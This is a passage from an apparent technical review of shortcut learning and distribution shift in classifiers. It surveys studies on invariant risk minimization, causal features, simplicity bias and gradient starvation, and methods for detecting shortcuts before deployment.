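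"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a non-linear predictor can come very close to satisfying IRM's objective, and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training data, while still depending on unstable features. At a site that differs enough from the training sites, this predictor gives the same answers as an ordinary model in nearly every case. If the unstable features' correlation with the label reverses there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a predictor, but it means that IRM can suffer from underspecification too.

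*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports further problems with the practical version of the method. In variations on the coloured digits, it failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

### Do causal features transfer better?

If causal relationships are stable, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy in a new population. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, including income, voting and death in hospital. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features in each dataset by how they relate causally to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causal, and obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also increase weight. They classed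 high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

Models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and new populations on all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. On seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly less than that of the causal models. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new population on all five tasks that had them. On the eight tasks where the researchers could test IRM and similar methods, none did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

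The strictly causal models used very little information. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and on seven of the tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal feature sets allow a fairer comparison. On 15 tasks, models that used these sets lost about as much accuracy as models that used all the features, so leaving out the other features brought no clear gain in stability.

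Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these datasets did not meet the theory's assumptions. In three tasks where the causal models had done especially badly, many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relationship to the answer changed most between populations. For many non-causal features, that relationship hardly changed.

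In a simulation, Machlanski and colleagues made an outcome depend on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. A model that used all the features did better than one that used only the causal feature when nothing changed between training and testing, but did worse when the non-causal relationships reversed.

They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misidentified the causes or lacked data on some variable that affected the results. That protects the theory but makes it less useful for forecasting. If researchers can identify the causal features only after seeing which ones stayed stable, the explanation is open to the same charge of circularity as the shortcut account. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but question how often its assumptions hold.

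Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. When a confounder's distribution differs between sites, the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them can all change at once. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input at every site, but a model trained on the pooled data predicted that it fell. A model trained with IRM made a similar mistake. The model got the direction right when it was also given summary statistics about each site.

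Features that are not causes can help in this situation because they carry information about the hidden variable. In *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work, Reddy and colleagues reported the accuracy of several methods in new populations, using Nastl and Hardt's grouping of features.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
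| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features made little difference to the trees and slightly lowered the neural network's accuracy, so these results support using all the features less strongly than Nastl and Hardt's do.

Causal knowledge may be more useful when combined with a few labelled cases from the new site. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. Doctors may know that one symptom will look different there but be unsure whether another will. That leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of the disease and one that also uses the second symptom. A small sample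 of patients from the new population can help choose between them.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of labelled cases must be at least about log(number of candidates) divided by the gap between the candidates' errors at the new site. With far fewer cases, no procedure can reliably benefit from the better candidate. Larger changes at the site tend to produce larger gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new site is very different.

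### Splitting a loss into two parts

After a model fails, researchers can estimate how much of the increase in error came from a change in the mix of cases and how much from a change in the relationship between inputs and answers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard calculation. Researchers apply the model's old error rate for each kind of case to the new mix of cases. The resulting increase in error is due to the changed mix, and the rest is due to the changed relationship.

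The table applies this to a model that always follows the ward marker.

| | Share of home patients | Error at home | Share of new patients | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and lung sign agree | 86% | 0.6% | 50% | 10% |
| Marker and lung sign disagree | 14% | 32% | 50% | 90% |

With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, the model's error would rise from 5% to about 16%. Changed inputs therefore account for 11 of the 45 percentage points lost, and a changed relationship accounts for the other 34. Both parts of the loss come from the change in the marker's reliability, since nothing else changed. The calculation describes the loss but does not identify the marker as its cause.

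Performance can also fall much more for one group of patients than it does on average, so the framework in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* checks for subgroups in which either kind of change causes a large drop.

In practice, the old or new population may contain kinds of cases that the other lacks, so their error rates in the two populations cannot be compared. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by training a second classifier to predict which population a case came from. They measure the changed relationship mainly on cases that this classifier cannot easily assign to one population, because such cases are common in both. They tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job, using failures they had caused themselves.

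| Training data | Main source of the loss | Accuracy in the target population | Remedy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; used in Maryland | Changed relationship | 61% | Add education | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under; used for all ages | Changed inputs | 66% | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under; used for all ages | Changed inputs | 69% | Give older people more weight | 80% |

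Cai and colleagues used satellite images to test a training method that makes a model represent data from two populations in similar ways. The method reduced the drop in performance caused by changed inputs but increased the drop caused by a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and the model did no better overall.

Which kind of change dominates may depend on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changed relationships are common in tables because important variables are missing, while changed inputs are common in images because people everywhere label the same picture the same way. But the distinction depends on what counts as the input. If it is the whole X-ray, only the inputs have changed, because a radiologist would give the same diagnosis at either hospital. For a model that uses only the ward marker, the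 relationship between the marker and the diagnosis has changed.

All these calculations require the right answers for cases at the new site, so they diagnose a failure that has already happened. They can still help predict failures elsewhere. An analyst who learns that education was the missing variable can compare education levels in other states before using the model there.

### Failures that neither account covers

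The Maryland failure fits neither account well. The model had not learned a marker that its developers could remove, and retraining it with new seeds would not have supplied the missing information about education. People with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states, and any model using those inputs would have had to treat them alike. The model trained only on young people is closer to underspecification, because its training data did not determine how it should treat a 50-year-old. But the developers could have predicted trouble from the ages alone, without comparing any models.

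Failures in medical use can be harder to classify. Hundreds of hospitals use a model from Epic, an American medical records company, to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Cai and colleagues cite an external validation by Wong and colleagues, who found that the model performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed. The cause isn't clear from that result alone, since the model might rely on hospital routines that vary between sites, or Epic and the outside researchers might have counted sepsis cases differently. Altering the suspected features would test the shortcut account, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it to test for underspecification.

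In 2020, Beede and colleagues described a failure with a more visible cause. Clinics in Thailand had started using a deep learning system to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system refused to grade photographs below a set quality, and nurses often had to take them in poor lighting. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Such problems can harm patient care even if the model grades every accepted photograph correctly. r and q′ would not reveal them, because both describe only the cases that receive an answer. Someone who knew nothing about the network could have predicted these problems by taking a few photographs in the clinic and trying to upload them.

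Nobody knows what share of real failures neither account explains. To count them, researchers would have to examine the model, the patients and how staff used the system in each case, but most published evaluations report only the model's score.

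## Can one tell before training which shortcut a model will learn?

Engineers can measure how much a classifier depends on a ward marker only after training it. To predict this before training, they need a rule for working out from the data and the training method which feature the classifier will use. Researchers have such rules for small artificial problems, but for natural images they have only rankings of features, which don't help if nobody thought to list the right ones.

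### A case to work by hand

Suppose each training example has a label y, which is +1 for pneumonia and −1 for no pneumonia. The core feature equals y, and the spurious feature equals By, where B is a positive number. Every training point is then y(1, B), and either feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. Many pairs of weights get every training point right. In such cases, ordinary training slowly approaches the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. This rule has the shortest weights, measured by √(w₁² + w₂²), that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here that means w₁ + Bw₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weights that satisfy it are

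w = (1, B)/(1 + B²)

If the spurious feature reverses at a new hospital, each point becomes y(1, −B). Its score multiplied by its label y is then (1 − B²)/(1 + B²), so the model classifies it correctly only if B is less than 1.

| | B = 0.5 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (core, spurious) | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Score on training points | 1 | 1 |
| Score if the spurious feature is missing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
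| Score if it reverses | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy if it reverses | 100% | 0% |

The training correlation is perfect in both cases, so it can't explain why one rule keeps working and the other fails. The difference comes from the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature, which anyone can measure before training. This relative size also depends on how the engineer prepares the data. Rescaling both features to the same spread would set B to 1 and leave the reversed score at exactly zero.

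### Geometric skew

If the training set also includes a few patients whose spurious feature points to the wrong label, some training points are y(1, −B). The weights must then also satisfy w₁ − Bw₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is (1, 0). The maximum-margin rule now ignores the spurious feature, whatever the value of B and however few such patients there are.

Real classifiers, by contrast, rely on backgrounds even when the training photographs include some cows on sand. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) traced the difference to two kinds of imbalance, or skew, that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

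The geometric skew arises because real core features vary, and some examples are harder to classify than others. It works as follows:

1. Classifying more examples by their core features takes longer weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and suspect that larger samples contain more hard examples.
2. The spurious feature splits the training set into a majority, for which it gives the right answer, and a minority, for which it gives the wrong one.
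3. Using core features for everyone takes weights of length W_all. Using them for the minority alone takes only W_min, which is much shorter because the minority is small.
4. The shortest overall solution therefore uses the spurious feature for the majority and the core features mainly for the minority.

If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, and k = W_min/W_all, the feature's weight must lie between 1 − 2√k and 1/k − 1. When k is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the feature then lowers a majority example's score by at least 1.2, so the model misclassifies an example that had scored 1. When k is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

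To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate low digits from high ones, adding a two-valued feature to represent background colour. They reversed the feature in testing. Test accuracy fell steadily as the feature's correlation with the label in training rose from zero to perfect. They also drew a line on CIFAR-10 images and matched its colour to the class only during training. A deep convolutional network lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy as a result.

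Another of their experiments shows how easily a forecaster could miss the relevant feature. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, and tint was not correlated with the animal. When every test image was green, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. Checking whether colour predicted the label would not have revealed the problem. The researchers later attributed the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

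### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, a model can rely on the spurious feature because training stops too soon. Suppose the spurious feature predicts the correct label for a share p of the training examples. At the start of training, all examples influence the weights about equally, so the spurious feature's weight grows in proportion to (2p − 1)B. If p is 0.9, its relative growth rate is 0.8B, compared with 1 for the core feature.

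A model puts more weight on a spurious feature that correlates more strongly with the label. Further training should remove this weight, but the adjustments shrink as the model becomes more confident. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving this ratio therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

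To isolate this effect, they built a training set containing each image twice, once with the spurious feature matching the label and once with it not matching. They then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying an image doesn't move any point, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

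The researchers proved that a linear model will not rely on the spurious feature if neither skew is present, the core feature is perfectly predictive, and a few other simplifying conditions hold. They expect deep networks to fail in other ways too. An engineer could estimate both skews before training the final model, but only for a feature they already suspect, because they need to know which examples belong to the minority.

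What a model learns also depends on the training objective. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model on data with a core feature that always predicted the label, a spurious feature that was ten times larger and right 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, using the noise to memorise those where the spurious feature was wrong. It classified fewer than 40% of test examples correctly when the spurious feature was wrong 90% of the time. The researchers also proved that, on the same kind of data, a linear rule giving every training example an equal score would use only the core feature.

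### Competitions between equally good features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two convolutional networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. They then tested how well a linear decoder could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, so they suggested examining an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features it might use. However, a network may not use all the information that a decoder can read from it.

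*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which features networks rely on when several predict the class equally well. In the training images, colour, scale, shape and orientation each identified the class perfectly, but in the test images they indicated different classes. Three very different kinds of network, each trained ten times, all relied mainly on colour. When colour no longer predicted the class, scale became dominant. With photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

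Colour came first in both studies, but the same ranking of features can't safely be assumed for other datasets. Hermann and Lampinen's networks represented shape better than texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. How a dataset presents a feature can matter more than whether the feature is a shape or a texture.

### Giving up accuracy for an easier feature

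When all the features predict the label perfectly, a network that relies on an easy one loses no accuracy on data like the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks would use an easy feature even when it was less accurate than a harder one, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while one whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

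In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones. A single threshold on the simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time. Each complex feature predicted it perfectly, but only if the network learned to divide the feature's values into seven bands. The networks scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature, so they had not learned to use the complex ones. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature.

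The researchers also joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to pictures of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle pictures alone.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off. A network relied more on a feature that a linear rule could extract than on one that required combining inputs in a more complicated way, even though the simpler feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time and the more complicated one 90% of the time.

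Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated these two influences. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract it. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 90%, varied the shortcut's predictivity, and multiplied the shortcut's size, as B does in the worked example. They compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

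When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the larger one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had little. The result for linear models is consistent with the worked example because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. A single linear rule is therefore best, and changing a feature's scale only changes the weight needed to express that rule. In the worked example, many rules separate the classes perfectly, so scale can determine which one training finds.

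Their theory gives a formula for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of

amplification × probit of predictivity

A shortcut that is right 85% of the time should overtake a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the probits of 90% and 85% (1.28 and 1.04). The derivation uses several approximations, so this figure is a guide for artificial data, not a threshold for real images. In experiments with pictures of a circle and a square, a deeper network also relied more on the larger object, even when that object's colour was the less reliable clue.

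### Gradient starvation

A network can fail to learn a useful feature because another feature already classifies most training examples correctly. Each training example contributes to the gradient, which determines how the weights change. Once the network can classify an example correctly using a feature it learned quickly, that example contributes little, and slower features receive too weak a signal to develop. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, in which frequent features hinder the learning of rarer ones.

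In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained networks to separate two curved clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, a network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer or changing the network's design didn't restore the curved boundary.

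In a simplified network with two overlapping features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger feature further provably reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Feature strength can be calculated before training from the training data and the network's starting weights. But a feature in this calculation is a mathematical direction, and someone still has to work out whether it corresponds to anything recognisable, such as colour or a scanner.

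The larger experiments used datasets with known spurious features. On the coloured digits introduced earlier, ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data but 23.7% when the colours were reversed. A network trained without colour scored 73.0% on the test, so the digits contained the information it needed. On celebrity photographs, a network that classified hair colour was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate for its worst group. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. These results fit the theory, but the researchers already knew which features to suspect.

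### Recent theory and pretrained models

Newer work predicts both which feature a network will prefer and when it will learn each one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input is a spurious clue. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the clue first, and that this suppresses the correct rule. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the clue is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the clue were absent.

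The full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule too, without forgetting the clue. A forecast may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

Which rule a model learns can also depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule once, plus extra bits for every label the rule predicts imperfectly. If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description beyond 20,000 examples.

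A method for predicting the dataset size at which a network switches features was tested on handwritten digits with coloured ink and small watermarks. The experiments varied how reliable the features were and how many watermarks a network had to memorise. Across these settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. More data could help or harm, because it moved networks from colour to the digit's shape when shape was the better predictor, but from shape to the watermarks when the watermarks predicted the training labels better.

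Marty and colleagues started their networks from random weights. They suggest that pretraining could make complex core features easier to learn, but they did not test this. Hermann and colleagues provide some evidence on pretrained models from Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pictured against water or land. Networks relied less on the background when it was made smaller or its colour was removed, and networks pretrained on ImageNet showed a similar effect. From these results one can predict whether such a change will make a network rely more or less on a feature, but not which feature a new pretrained model will use.

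*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also measured availability on Waterbirds, where land birds were so common that favouring their label became a shortcut in itself. It found that the measure could not detect a shortcut that a network learned after another shortcut.

What counts as simple may also differ between networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the simplicity bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. A forecast therefore has to specify the network as well as the data.

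### Does "simple" just mean "learned"?

If researchers call colour simple because networks learn it, simplicity cannot explain why networks learn colour. This circularity is a risk because there is no agreed measure of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and lists several rival ideas of what makes a feature simple, including that it varies slowly across inputs, that a decoder can read it from an untrained network, and that a short program can compute it.

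The objection applies more to those studies in which researchers can obtain the measure only after seeing which feature the network prefers.

| Study | Measure | Is it independent of the preference it explains? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Straight pieces in the boundary | Yes: they set it when building the artificial data |
| Hermann and colleagues, artificial data | Amplification or size in the image | Yes: they set it before training |
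| Hermann and Lampinen | Readability from an untrained network | Yes, but they proposed it as a forecast after comparing it with trained networks |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Strength at the start of training | Yes, but they tested it on known shortcuts |
| Marty and colleagues | Description length | Yes: it comes from separate networks trained on each feature alone |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Size of the smallest network that can memorise the labels | Partly: it comes from separate networks, but they used it to explain preferences already observed |
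| Hermann and colleagues, Waterbirds | Excess reliance on the background | No: they inferred availability from the preference itself |

Using networks to measure simplicity is not circular in itself, because the measurement could be made for two new features and used to predict which one a different network would use. Scimeca and colleagues found that the smallest network able to memorise the labels had 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation, which matches the order of preference they had already seen.

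The Waterbirds result is more circular. Hermann and colleagues saw that networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and concluded that it must be more available. By itself, this conclusion only renames the preference. They later changed the background in ways they expected to make it less available, which is a better test because the networks' reliance on it fell but might not have.

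Simplicity bias is hard to study in natural data, and better measures alone will not solve the problem. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier researchers tested simplicity bias on partly artificial datasets. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), many measures of the bias need carefully controlled data, and comparing large models on the same task remains difficult.

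Even a correct ranking of features can omit the one the model uses. In Scimeca and colleagues' face experiment, the networks were perfectly accurate on images like the training data. Ethnicity, gender and age together could not fully explain that accuracy, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. To predict the pneumonia model's shortcut, researchers would have had to list metal tokens and scanner differences as possible cues before ranking them.

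## How well do warnings issued before deployment work?

Before training, researchers can only rank the shortcuts they have thought of. Later, they can also record how a network changes during training, experiment on the finished model, and collect images from the new hospital before any doctor has diagnosed them. The table lists five kinds of warning that use such information. None covers everything a forecaster might want to know: whether a model will fail, which of several models will fail, on which inputs, and by how much.

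| Kind of warning | What it needs | What it can forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm during training | Measurements from the training run | Whether a known kind of failure is about to appear |
| Shortcut testing | Labels for a suspected attribute, and many retrained models | Whether unequal error rates depend on that attribute |
| Shortcut discovery | The finished model and some labelled examples | Which features might cause a failure |
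| Tests on other datasets | Labelled data from other sources | Which of several models will do better |
| Estimates from unlabelled cases | Cases from the new site, without the right answers | How far accuracy will fall there |

### Alarms during training

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tried to predict a failure while the network was still learning. Monin trained small convolutional networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each training image had one coloured pixel in its corner that always indicated the right label. In many runs, the network at first did about equally well on images with and without the pixel, and a lasting gap opened only later.

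The alarm uses only information from training:

1. At each step, record nine quantities, such as the training loss, the network's average confidence and the size of the last change to its weights.
2. Summarise the last 100 values of each quantity by their mean, spread and slope, and add the current value.
3. Combine these 36 numbers in a weighted sum, and convert it into a probability that a lasting gap of more than five percentage points will open within 200 steps.

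Monin set the weights using some runs and tested the alarm on others. The test used equal numbers of moments from the last 200 steps before a gap and from earlier in the same runs. The alarm was right about 74% of these moments, and about 71% and 72% in two further batches of runs. An alarm based on training time alone did no better than guessing. In runs where no gap opened, the full alarm went off at about 3% of moments. An alarm that used only the current values went off at 75% to 82% of moments in those runs.

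The 3% false alarm rate is less reassuring than it looks. If the alarm also went off at only 3% of the earlier moments in runs that later failed, its 74% accuracy would mean it detected only about half of the moments just before a gap. If it detected more, it must also have gone off too early more often. The alarm makes a new forecast at every step, so a 3% rate could mean 360 false alarms in a 12,000-step run.

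Monin also selected runs using information that a real forecaster would not have. To enter the accuracy test, a run had to reach 75% accuracy, develop a gap, and last at least 500 steps before the gap opened. Checking the last two conditions requires test results on images without the pixel. The test left out runs that failed sooner, so it doesn't show whether the alarm would have detected those failures. In ordinary use, the moments before a failure may also make up much less than half of the total, and a larger share of the alarms would then be false.

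The alarm's accuracy fell to 58% when Monin applied it unchanged to a fully connected network. A version that used only the network's confidence and the spread of its predicted probabilities reached 65%. All the fully connected runs in this test developed a gap, so the test could not measure how often the alarm goes off falsely in runs without a gap. Monin does not claim that the alarm would work for larger models or other distribution shifts.

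### Testing for a suspected shortcut

A model may encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed an experiment to tell these cases apart:

1. Train a network to detect a condition, and give it a second output that predicts the patient's age.
2. Vary how the age output affects the layers that both outputs share. At one extreme, training strengthens the information about age in those layers, and at the other it removes most of it.
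3. Freeze the shared layers and measure how accurately a new output can read age from them.
4. Measure unfairness, here the extent to which the model's error rates change with age.
5. Repeat this for 25 settings and five random seeds, and check whether the models that encode more age are also less fair.

In the table, a positive correlation means that models with a stronger encoding of the attribute were less fair.

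| Condition | Attribute | Rank correlation | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| The same, with a stronger link to age | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| The same, balanced by age | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The second and third rows are a good check on the method. Brown and colleagues removed selected patients from the training data, either to widen the average age gap between patients with and without fluid from about 3 years to 11 or to eliminate it. The correlation rose when the gap widened and disappeared when it was eliminated. Widening the gap also raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901, so an ordinary test would have favoured the less fair models.

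How well a model encodes age is a poor warning by itself. Among models that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life with balanced data and 47% with age-linked data.

The acne result suggests that shortcut testing can also prevent false alarms, but the evidence is weak. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the models encoded age and missed acne more often in older patients. This pattern suggests a shortcut, but Brown and colleagues found no clear relationship between encoding and unfairness, and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. With no more than 125 models in each case, the difference could easily be chance.

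This test requires age labels and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital that buys a finished product can't use it. The test also shows only whether a training setup tends to produce the shortcut, not how strong the shortcut is. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute (here, age) that harms fairness without considerably improving performance. A positive result is therefore of little help in predicting how much accuracy a model will lose at another hospital.

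### Searching for shortcuts nobody suspected

To test a model for a shortcut, researchers must first have a possible shortcut in mind. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for possible shortcuts in a trained image classifier by examining its mistakes. They break the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, which they call concepts. For each misclassified image, they calculate a small change to this activity that would push the network towards the right answer, and record which concepts the change adds or removes.

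Suppose a network mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird. The image already contains the bird's shape, so if adding a water background corrects the mistake, that suggests the network relies on the background. A concept scores high if corrections tend to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly chosen that class.

On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts mostly showed background. Their average correlation with the background label was 0.39, against 0.15 for the other concepts. On celebrity photographs, where gender is the known shortcut for hair colour, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the method is poor at isolating an attribute as complex as gender.

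The method also needs labelled images that the network gets wrong. In the two-hospital example, if the ward marker were right for every patient at the home hospital, a model that followed it would make no mistakes there, and the auditors would have to find images from elsewhere in which the marker was wrong.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, report hits and misses more directly. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which a target sound, such as applause, always occurred with a second sound, such as laughter. To find out what a classifier had learned, they masked short segments of each clip and kept the segments whose masking most affected its answer. Six audio-language models described these segments, and another language model grouped the descriptions into concepts. The researchers kept a concept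 if descriptions from at least three of the six models supported it.

The accuracies below give equal weight to clips with the target sound and clips without it.

| Target and second sound | Accuracy with the second sound | Accuracy without it | Did the audit name the second sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% | 87% | Yes |
| Car and male speech | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% | 58% | Yes, as "speaking" |
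| Bird and wind | 89% | 71% | No, only "continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 79% | 80% | No, and the classifier had not learned this shortcut |

The audit identified three of the four learned shortcuts and did not falsely flag the clock, the only control. But one control is too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and the shortcut the audit missed caused an 18-point drop, larger than the drops caused by two of the three it found.

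Bolaños and colleagues also audited five classifiers trained without the second sounds. They counted all five audits as successes because each list of results included the target sound, regardless of what else was on it. For applause, "beep" had more support than "applause", and "explosion" also appeared. The researchers trace the beep to music that cuts off abruptly, and the explosion to language models misidentifying applause. An auditor who didn't know how the researchers had built the data would have had to investigate both.

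Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, measured false alarms from 12 shortcut detectors on artificial data in which they controlled how strongly a hidden attribute, such as a patient's sex, showed up. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none, and four never reported one in this experiment. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree therefore meant that four of the remaining five had to report a shortcut. This rule eliminated the false alarms but made the audit less sensitive, because only five detectors agreed when the two groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations.

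On chest X-rays from Stanford, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged the models as encoding sex. Without the three detectors that always raise an alarm, the count is three to five of ten. Cajas and colleagues add that finding an attribute in a model does not prove that the model uses it, which agrees with the results of shortcut testing.

Few of these methods try to predict which inputs a model will get wrong. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) sort images by where a classifier's evidence overlaps with that of a second model trained to predict a sensitive attribute. They report that some of the groups contain a large share of the classifier's errors, so an auditor could inspect those first. The method requires a known attribute and a third model trained on balanced data. OODSelect also picks out groups of cases, but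 only after someone has labelled data from the new site.

### Do tests on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

Developers often choose between models by testing them on data from another source. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether such tests favour models that rely less on known shortcuts. They studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One known shortcut is to pick an answer near words in the passage that also appear in the question.

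For each of five shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by how much its accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each test. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column converts the correlation into the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, assuming no ties.

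| Test data | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
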